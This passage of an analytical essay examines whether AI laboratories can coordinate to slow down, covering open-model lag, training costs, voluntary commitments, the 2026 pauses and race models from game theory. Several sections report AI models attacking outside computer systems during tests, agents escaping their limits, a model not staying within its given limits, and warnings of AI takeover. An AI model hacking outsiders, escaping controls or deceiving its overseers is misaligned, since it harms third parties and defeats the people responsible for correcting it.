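To get this figure, Epoch takes the best open model available on each day and finds the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. It allows for uncertainty by recalculating the scores many times from resampled test results, and counts an open model as having caught up if it wins at least 5% of these comparisons, which is a lenient threshold. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months. The true gap is probably larger still, because developers of open models seem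 to tune them more to public tests, and companies with closed models do not always release their best ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a gap of about seven months on one of Epoch's own tests, which asks about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

Specialists disagree about how much a few months matter. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, judged in April that the best open models from Moonshot, Xiaomi and DeepSeek were comparable in intelligence to the leading closed ones and cost between a sixth and a half as much. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with the model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025. But they thought the newest open models, from Zhipu and Moonshot, could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic rich.

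If the leading laboratories stopped, the others would probably take longer to pass them than the measured lag of four to seven months, because the followers' progress depends partly on the leaders. Followers learn from the leaders' products what is possible, and some train their own models on the answers of stronger ones. A pause would deprive them of a source of ideas and training material, and would probably slow them down as well.

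### The price of staying in front

Rising costs may reduce the number of companies at the frontier. Epoch found that spending on the largest training runs grows by a factor of 2.4 each year. At that rate, a developer that could lead with a $100 million model would need almost $1.4 billion to lead again three years later.

Anthropic (2026) announced in May that it had raised $65 billion in a single round, 13 times what it had hoped in 2023 to raise over two years. OpenAI raised $122 billion in its latest round, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Few new companies can raise such sums. In March 2024, Microsoft hired two of Inflection's three founders and most of its staff, nine months after Inflection had raised $1.3 billion. Musk merged xAI with his rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026.

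The number of developers at the frontier can shrink even as the number behind it grows. As chips and methods improve, any given level of capability becomes cheaper to reach, so more developers can reach it. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* counts 32 models trained with more than 10²³ operations by 2022 and 127 by 2024.

The second trend matters more for Yudkowsky's argument. If AI becomes able to kill everyone at some fixed level of capability, a small group will reach that level first, and high costs may keep the group small. But the cost of reaching it will then fall, and others will follow within a year or two, as they did with GPT-4. High costs at the frontier therefore make it easier to bring the leading companies together, but those companies would still have to act before the others catch up.

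### Failed coordination or a growing industry

More companies also entered the car and smartphone markets once someone had shown they were profitable, and that isn't usually called a failure of coordination. A group fails to coordinate when its members would all prefer some joint outcome but can't bring it about. Most of the entrants of 2023 showed no sign of preferring a world with fewer AI laboratories. Mistral's founders wanted open European models, and Li was responding to demand. They either did not believe AI was likely to kill everyone or did not think their own models brought that closer.

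Musk fits the idea of failed coordination better than a company that sees no danger, because he asked for a pause, did not expect to get one, and built a laboratory. Anthropic also fits better, if it believed both its public warning about races and what it told investors. The difference matters because a promise that rivals will stop too gives a company that sees no danger little reason to stop.

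More laboratories make a voluntary agreement harder, because each one may refuse to join or may cheat. Formal models of AI races suggest that more teams can also mean more risk. If every laboratory had to check every other, four laboratories would need six pairwise arrangements, while the 12 developers on Epoch's list would need 66. A shared inspectorate would reduce this to 12 inspections, but somebody would have to set it up and pay for it.

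An enforced halt depends less on the number of laboratories, because governments would be the parties to it. Of Epoch's 12 developers, seven are American, three are Chinese, one is French and one is Saudi. Four governments could therefore have bound them all, and another American start-up would not have increased the number of governments needed. Those governments could also have monitored the supply of chips. Nearly all of the Western entrants depended on Nvidia, which would have been much easier to monitor than its customers.

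Any rule based on computation would still need a threshold. Epoch AI warns that regulators will have to either cope with a large number of models under a fixed threshold or raise the threshold over time. Raising it would limit the number of regulated models, but only by exempting some that once counted as dangerous enough to regulate. That is reasonable if experience has shown those models to be harmless. But if the danger begins at a fixed level of computation, raising the threshold would defeat the rule's purpose, because it would exempt the late and poorly funded developers that Yudkowsky worried about most.

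Published weights are harder to control than extra laboratories. Inspectors can close a data centre, but they can't recover every copy of a file that thousands of people have downloaded. An agreement made after a dangerous model's release could prevent stronger successors but would do little about the model itself. An agreement to contain that model would have to be in force before anyone published its weights.

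## Commitments, agreements and pauses after the race began

By the summer of 2023, some of the companies that had rushed out chatbots were making joint safety promises. They made more over the next year and later weakened several. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their own training. Very little of this was legally binding.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

On 21 July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test new models before release, with help from outsiders, and to protect the weights of unreleased ones. They also promised to share information about risks and report publicly on what their models could do. Nine more companies joined over the following year. The commitments applied to models more powerful than those already available, and did not limit how fast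 a company could develop them. The White House could embarrass a company that broke its commitments but had no real means of punishing it.

In a 2025 paper, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. On protecting model weights, 11 of the 16 scored zero. These zeros are partly due to the method, which gives no credit to a company that guards its weights well but keeps the details secret. But they also mean that outsiders could not tell whether most of the companies had kept that promise.

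Five days after the White House event, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and sharing good practice. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum did roughly what its founders had said it would, but they had not given it the power to inspect members or tell them to wait.

Anthropic went further on its own in September 2023 by publishing its first Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models into levels by how dangerous their abilities were and set out the safeguards each level required. If its models were about to reach a level it lacked the safeguards for, Anthropic would pause training until those safeguards were ready, except in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI recklessly. Changes to the policy needed approval from Anthropic's board, which was also the only body that could enforce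 it.

On 30 October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to tell the US government about any training run above 10²⁶ operations, nearly five times Epoch's estimate of the amount used to train GPT-4. The requirement was binding, but it lasted less than fifteen months because President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

On 1 November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union issued the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. They agreed that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and that countries should cooperate on the risks. The declaration's main achievement was that the United States and China both signed it, but it created no duties for its signatories. The summits continued, but in Paris in February 2025 the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement.

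The boldest joint promise came in May 2024, before a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies, including xAI, Mistral and China's Zhipu, agreed to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable. They committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below that level. They also promised to publish their safety policies before the Paris summit.

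This was nominally a conditional pause that American, European and Chinese developers had all accepted, but each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had crossed them. The publishing deadline was the only part that outsiders could easily check. Most of the companies met it, though xAI had just a draft.

### How the promises held

In August 2025, 60 British legislators wrote a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing details of its safety tests. Google denied this, and the legislators had no power to enforce the commitments.

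OpenAI had loosened its own policy that April. It announced that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it would first check that the risk had changed and would publicly disclose any adjustment.

In February 2026, Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic's revised policy dropped its promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It promised instead to publish safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

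A reasonable argument for the change is that if Anthropic stopped while a less careful company was level with it, that company would take the lead and the world might be no safer. But the new rule requires a pause only when Anthropic has the least to lose by pausing. Two companies that were level could both follow the rule and continue, each citing the other, however dangerous their models had become. The original promise was worth more because it did not depend on what rivals did. Anthropic withdrew it without having announced a pause under it.

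### The employees' letter

In June 2026 Anthropic said it would favour a pause after all, but only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). The company feared recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors without people directing each step.

This was closer to a conditional offer than anything the laboratories had said in reply to the open letter of March 2023, but it named no partners and included no agreement to sign. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* notes that Anthropic offered few specifics beyond citing agreements on nuclear missiles as a loose model. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine he did not think the call was genuine. OpenAI had taken a different position that week.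 According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), it wrote that decisions about pace "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group" and that democratic governments had to set the rules.

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading laboratories published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wanted the US government to support international work on technical and governance methods for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together did not exist.

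The signatories asked for the ability to slow down later if necessary, not for an immediate slowdown. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among them. A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first day as *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. It includes the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division and a co-founder of Anthropic. Almost half of the signatories (533) worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The number of signatories later reached 1,386.

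Unlike most signatories of the 2023 letter, many of these people trained large models for a living, and some helped decide what their companies trained next. But they gave up little by endorsing research into ways to slow AI development, and their employers were happy to join in. Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that the official accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the letter. OpenAI's statement, which thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future", much as the company had in 2023.

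Fist and Khan, who work at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, took the letter seriously but did not endorse a slowdown. They thought the government should prepare for one by choosing measures that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated.

### The pauses of August

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had attacked other organisations' computer systems during tests. Most of the pauses that followed were responses to such incidents.

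OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release. In this type of training, a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards. The company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra*. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that it also shifted resources to safety. OpenAI began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

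Anthropic wrote on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. It had also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

The two pauses came close together, but each company decided independently about its own systems, and neither made its pause conditional on the other's. Neither stopped all training. The pauses show that a laboratory will interrupt profitable work when its own models' behavior alarms it. They are weaker evidence of restraint in competition with rivals, because a company whose models have just attacked outsiders has legal and commercial reasons to fix the problem before continuing.

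### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Dario Amodei went further on 12 September and called on the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and a more capable system that behaved as badly as those in the summer's incidents could cause catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company would give outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's. They would check that it followed its own safety rules, and would examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
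2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because companies cannot legally agree on everything.
3. Democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify it.

The first step is useful mainly because it makes the others possible. A company that has promised to slow down can't easily prove that it has, and its rivals have good reason to doubt it. Evaluators with access to the company's training runs could tell rivals whether it had kept its promise, which nobody could do in March 2023.

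Amodei was not proposing a halt, and he wrote that the 2023 proposal for a pause had "made little sense". He argued that models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying them would have taught researchers little about the dangers. He thought researchers could now learn enough from models that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good argument about alignment research, but it doesn't address the 2023 letter's other purpose, which was to give governments time to set up regulators and track computing power. Six weeks earlier, Amodei's employees had complained that the tools for slowing AI down still did not exist.

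Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he promised OpenAI would also bring in outside evaluators. This is the clearest case in 2026 of one laboratory matching another's commitment.

Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that he endorsed no particular policy. He later added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about Amodei's first worry, about what models do inside the laboratory.

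Demis Hassabis of DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. He seemed to think that no agreement is needed if each company delays its own dangerous models. That would work only if every company, including those that are behind, recognised the danger in time and accepted the disadvantages of waiting.

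The governments whose help Amodei wanted were unenthusiastic. Alberto writes that Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's state-owned *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The newspaper's claim had some basis, since The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Amodei also wanted to restrict China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. A country has little reason to join a slowdown if it expects its rival to use the slowdown to stay ahead.

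Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that commercial incentives were driving a race to the bottom but objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A common speed limit would benefit the company in the lead, whatever its motives. This is a reason to have someone else set the limit, but it doesn't cast doubt on the need for one.

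METR, the nonprofit that grew out of the team that tested GPT-4 for OpenAI, began the evaluators' work at Anthropic. Six of its researchers have had access similar to an employee's since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. In November they reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast because of AI's help, which the public could previously have learned only from the company. But thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a critical but sympathetic commentary, judges that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators everything it promised, because full access would expose trade secrets and cause a lot of trouble.

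### OpenAI's eleven days

Eight days after Amodei's essay, another incident led OpenAI to stop far more work than it had in August. It paused training and testing of its most capable models and stopped running them with tools. Work resumed on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, according to the company's statement in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

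OpenAI used the time to have teams of AI agents attack its own defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company repaired. It also restricted internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that in October the research groups METR and Redwood reported further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

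This pause was also unilateral, and no rival joined it. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on its third day, as Reuters reported, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon the day before it ended. The launches show that Altman's and Amodei's agreement on pacing, ten days old when Opus 5.5 came out, had not changed what either company planned to do when its rival paused. They don't show what Anthropic and Google were training in late September, because both must have trained those models earlier.

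OpenAI made a more expensive decision in the same period. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given in internal tests. OpenAI again acted alone, and the report gave no new release date. The company had rushed out ChatGPT, a much less valuable product, four years earlier.

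### What governments agreed and what they required

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit described it as voluntary and legally unenforceable. A few days later he named Jay Clayton to lead the government's work on superintelligence.

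The accord resembles the commitments of 2023 but pays more attention to what companies do internally. Meta and xAI joined it, having not promised on their own to use outside evaluators. It did not provide the tools for slowing down that the employees had requested in July. On the day of the signing, Trump said that he would never "stifle" AI.

Four days earlier, after Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a series of talks. Axios reported that the Americans called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and that another exchange was due by November. The two governments did not agree to any limit on training, but a stricter agreement could build on the incident channel, since governments that want to restrain AI together first need to tell each other what has gone wrong.

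Binding law has developed mainly in the European Union and the American states. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of the largest general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. From August 2026 the European Commission can fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. No other authority in this history has had comparable power over companies that resist, but the Commission has much less power over a model that an American laboratory uses only internally. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the law's duties for AI in high-risk uses, such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028.

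California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety policy, follow it and report serious incidents. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round in May, so publicity probably deters a company more than the fine does. New York's similar law takes effect on 1 January 2027. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), the lead sponsors of three state laws called the summer's incidents "a warning shot to us all".

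A law like California's could turn a company's voluntary promise into a legal duty. But thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote one safety document to satisfy that law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate document. With two documents, a company can put its more ambitious promises in the one the state does not enforce.

The United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Punto Informatico considers legislation more likely under the incoming Democratic Congress, but Trump can veto it.

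### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of text. The run was due to start in November and will now start in January 2027 at the earliest, at least six weeks late. Amodei said that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the delay, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. The delay is therefore better evidence of voluntary restraint than the pauses of August and September.

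Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run models, and was moving over a hundred more. Small-scale research continued. Reuters adds that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, without saying for how long.

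Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial". That is reasonable in commercial terms, since a typical model has held first place on Epoch's index for about seven weeks. The delay was unlikely to end America's lead, because it is much shorter than the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed on average. It also fits Anthropic's February policy, under which the company would consider pausing only from a position of strength.

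The company also adopted a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research into making future models more capable. It may use the model for safety and security work if it has judged the model safe to run. This gives people some time to study each model before the company uses it to help build the next one.

Amodei recommended that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own wait is about a quarter of that minimum, although he said it might get longer. Reuters interpreted this as a sign of the pressure on the company to satisfy investors and keep up with its rivals. A company that waits alone loses time to its competitors, whereas a common rule would delay them all equally.

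*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) included the waiting period among five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess risks when they start training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as when they release it. Official or approved outsiders would test their models, and evaluators would work inside the companies. The authorities could stop the training or use of any model whose safeguards did not match its abilities. This power would let a regulator impose the kind of pause that Anthropic had once promised to impose on itself.

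thezvi supported much of this but doubted that it would have teeth, because a company that wanted to could write a risk report that satisfied the rules and revealed little.

OpenAI did not announce a matching delay. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay later the same day calling for shared safety standards and evolving limits on how intelligent AI systems may become.

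### MIRI's response

MIRI kept its position as the laboratories began to slow down. Its Technical Governance Team had already drafted a treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposed halting dangerous advances until development could continue without risks such as human extinction, while letting people keep using today's safe applications. The agreement would limit the scale of training and restrict certain research, so it covers both chips and algorithms, as Yudkowsky had said any halt must. The team also welcomes smaller steps, and called a US Senate bill on evaluating AI risks "exciting".

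Four days after Amodei's first essay, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, a review of the year since Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They complained that OpenAI had been only partly open when it disclosed the summer's incidents in July, and that an August report had revealed something much worse.

In an interview published on 21 October, Soares, now MIRI's president, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 50%, though he does not think this is inevitable. IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings* (2026) reports that he wants governments to stop the training of general-purpose AI and researchers to work on specialised systems, such as those for cancer research.

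MIRI's researchers were no longer the only specialists who wanted a stop. After METR's report on Anthropic, Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, warned that AIs might take over within six to twelve months. He called for a pause until alignment and security were much better, as thezvi recounts in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

Amodei wrote in his second essay that stopping or pausing was "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that AI can be built safely. The first reason would not apply to a halt that included those states, as MIRI proposes, but the other two would. thezvi therefore asked him whether he would want a pause if every relevant party joined it. In June Anthropic had suggested that it might, if enough laboratories in enough countries agreed to stop. Amodei's wording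 in November leaves it unclear whether the company still holds that view.

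## How far the record shows that coordination failed

Voluntary restraint broke down often enough after 2021 that relying on it is worrying. It is harder to say whether coordination failed, because companies that never tried to act together did not find out whether they could. No government tried to enforce a halt, so the record contains no direct test of one.

### The episodes side by side

| Episode | Did the developer think the system dangerous? | Did it hold back? | Could rivals see that? | What ended the restraint? |
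|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's LaMDA, 2021–2023 | It feared errors, bias and damage to its reputation | Yes, for 18 months before ChatGPT appeared | Yes, Google had demonstrated LaMDA | ChatGPT's success |
| Anthropic's Claude, 2022–2023 | No, but it feared starting a race | Yes, for some months | Hardly: they heard rumours of a chatbot | ChatGPT's release |
| ChatGPT and Bing, 2022–2023 | No, though some Microsoft staff warned of harm | No | – | – |
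| OpenAI's GPT-4, 2022–2023 | Somewhat, though early tests were reassuring | For at least six months of safety work | Not until the launch | OpenAI judged it ready |
| The request for a pause, 2023 | The signatories feared future models | No laboratory announced a pause | – | – |
| OpenAI's pauses, August and September 2026 | Yes, after its agents escaped their limits | For two weeks, then 11 days | Yes | OpenAI strengthened its safeguards |
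| Anthropic's next model, 2026–2027 | It feared what faster progress would bring | For at least six weeks | Yes | Training may begin in January |

In all these cases each company decided for itself. The Seoul commitments of 2024 came nearest to a joint promise, but each company kept the right to judge when the commitments applied. The record therefore contains several cases in which one laboratory's caution failed to restrain the others, but none in which laboratories agreed to wait, set up a way to check compliance, and then broke the agreement.

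The biggest difference is how the restraint ended. In 2022, a rival's launch was enough to make Google give up eighteen months of caution. In September 2026, Anthropic and Google both announced new models while OpenAI was paused, but OpenAI still waited until it thought it had repaired its safeguards.

Anthropic had not announced that it was holding Claude back, so its decision could hardly influence OpenAI. Everyone could see that Google had a conversational model and wasn't releasing it, but this did not persuade OpenAI to wait. Google's caution may even have left a gap in the market. A company that sees a rival holding back still doesn't know how long the rival will continue or what it would want in return.

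The table also leaves out anything that never became public. If a laboratory quietly abandoned a dangerous model, that omission makes the laboratories' conduct look worse than it was. But omissions can also make it look better, because companies like to announce their restraint, whereas cut corners usually become public only through leaks.

### How careful teams can end up racing

Companies don't have to be reckless to race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used a small mathematical model to show how competition could push teams into risks that they would rather avoid. (Shulman contributed to it while he was a research fellow at MIRI.)

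Each team in the model has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

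Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it by choosing slightly less than *s* − *d*, and its expected payoff is then roughly *s* − *d*. If the follower lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). The follower has no reason to overtake as long as *s* − *d* is no more than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without being overtaken, so it chooses *d*/*e*, or 1 if *d*/*e* is more than 1.

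With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses 0.6 and the chance falls to 40%. At an enmity of 0.3 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

Both teams could do better by agreeing to be completely safe. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader can expect 0.6 and the follower 0.3 without an agreement, compared with 1 and 0.5 if both kept to one. But the follower could then break its promise, win with a safety level just under 0.7, and expect about 0.7 instead of 0.5. Because of this motive to cheat, coordination would fail unless someone enforced the agreement.

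Armstrong and colleagues also studied what happens with more teams and more information. Suppose that enmity is full and that capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2. Their formulas then give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

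Extra teams usually increase the danger because they shrink the leader's expected advantage. Information also tends to increase it, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, gains a reason to cut corners. But adding teams can lower the danger if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, because a weak and therefore reckless team is then less likely to win.

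The effect of information in the model fits the autumn of 2022, when a rumour about Claude seems to have been enough to make OpenAI hurry. It also seems to count against Amodei's proposal to put outside evaluators in laboratories. But the information in the model is about capability, and the teams cannot make binding promises. An evaluator who confirms that a company has stopped training provides a different kind of information, which an agreement would need. However, an evaluator inside a laboratory learns both kinds. METR's report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work was useful to the public, but it may also have alarmed competitors.

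The model can't show whether companies would agree to stop, because it assumes that somebody always builds the AI. It also doesn't specify how much enmity, *e*, to assume. If a disaster means that everyone dies, including the winner's staff, most people would consider that far worse than a rival's success, so *e* should be small. That is encouraging, but leads are also small. The top model on Epoch's index typically stays there for about seven weeks. If a leader is ahead by only 0.02, even an enmity of 0.1 lowers its safety level to 0.2.

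### A game in which restraint can last

In an assurance game, each side prefers to hold back if the other does too. Nobody gains by cheating on an agreement to wait, so the players need confidence in each other more than they need penalties for cheating. The laboratory in the earlier example that valued a general pause at 3 and carrying on alone at 2 had these preferences.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) describes a simple version of the race in which two players each decide whether to build. A player who builds gives up one unit. In an ordinary arms race, a player who builds alone also takes ten units from the other, so building is the better choice whatever the other player does. The better choice changes if building by either player creates a 50% chance that both lose ten units and nobody wins anything. A player who builds alone can then expect −1, compared with 0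 if neither builds. If the other player builds, the expected result is −6 for building too and −10 for holding back. Each player should therefore do whatever the other does.

With these payoffs, the game stays an arms race if the chance of disaster is below 45%. Above 90%, a player should never build. In between, each player's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Grace stresses that the numbers are made up and that the loss from human extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of building AI. If the loss from a disaster were 1,000 units, the lower boundary would fall from 45% to just under 1%. The upper boundary would stay at 90%, because a player who holds back still suffers from a disaster that the other player causes.

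For anyone who takes extinction seriously, a wide range of beliefs about the risk leads to an assurance game. Both players in this game would be content to keep an agreement not to build. But a race is also stable. If each player expects the other to build, both will build, even though both would prefer that neither did.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a similar conclusion about two states racing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. They assume that a state that races runs a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. When the states are almost level and fear losing the race more than the catastrophe, both race. If the states consider the catastrophe bad enough, it makes sense for each to pause if the other does. If they consider it worse still, each pauses whatever the other does. In some cases the leader pauses but the laggard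 keeps going because it sees a chance to overtake. American critics of a pause fear that China would do much the same.

Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a moratorium are still narrow but are improving as experts and the public become more worried. Their case that conditions are improving is weaker than their mathematics. The evidence includes open letters and opinion polls, and most of the people who sign letters or answer polls don't decide what to train. Two of the seven researchers also work for the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a moratorium of this kind.

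In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, racing towards it raises the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the AI. A government that puts survival first should therefore want an agreement. A chief executive who thinks his next model is just a better chatbot would not find this argument persuasive.

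### Whether anyone had really tried to slow down

MIRI's pessimism about developers doesn't depend on chatbots having been dangerous. Waiting was about as easy in late 2022 as it is ever likely to be, because only a few companies could build a good chatbot and OpenAI's staff did not expect theirs to attract many people. Google and Anthropic held back, and the race started anyway. There are more developers now, and much more money is at stake. When competition became fiercer, OpenAI and Anthropic loosened their safety policies. Anyone who still relies on voluntary restraint has to explain why it should work better under greater pressure.

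The natural explanation is fear, since a company may ignore a remote danger and still take an obvious one seriously. But this helps only if the danger becomes obvious in time, which doesn't happen in the "first critical try" that Yudkowsky describes.

Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers, published her essay on 22 December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT came out. She complained that people who feared extinction had spent years trying to design a safe superhuman AI but had dismissed slowing AI down as hopelessly ambitious. She thought this was a double standard, because designing a safe machine that could take over the world, before anybody else built a dangerous one, is also hopelessly ambitious by ordinary standards.

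Grace also argued that valuable technologies can be stopped. She listed technologies that people have slowed down for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear energy, geoengineering and human cloning. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have also mostly avoided genetically modifying people, although doing so might make a country more competitive, and as far as she knows there is no explicit agreement against it.

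These examples are good evidence that economic pressure can be overcome. But many of them involve regulators or strong public disapproval, so they are weaker evidence that competing companies will restrain themselves. Yudkowsky might add that one reckless AI laboratory could destroy the world, unlike a few reckless scientists editing the genes of babies.

Grace also argues that if an AI would probably kill the people who build it, then building it is a mistake, and a rival's willingness to make the same mistake is no reason to hurry. She compares this to the way people all over the world avoid eating sand. They don't need a treaty, because hardly anyone wants to eat sand once they know what it is. On this view, a developer mainly needs to hear the truth about the danger, and its restraint would then serve its own interest rather than being a sacrifice.

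That is correct if the danger is near-certain and the developer agrees that it is, but few developers do. Grace admits that most people are less pessimistic, which is why she then considers a game with a 50% chance of disaster.

She was right that hardly anyone had tried to slow AI down when the chatbot race began. Anthropic had delayed one product without telling anyone, and a general appeal for a pause followed in March. She also guessed, admittedly on little evidence, that convincing the ten most important laboratory leaders of the danger would produce "a decent slow-down". By late 2026 several of those leaders had said publicly that the industry should pace itself, but the only result so far is a delay of several weeks at one company. This counts against her guess but doesn't fully test it, because Zuckerberg remains unconvinced and the others may have agreed with an essay without being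 convinced of the danger.

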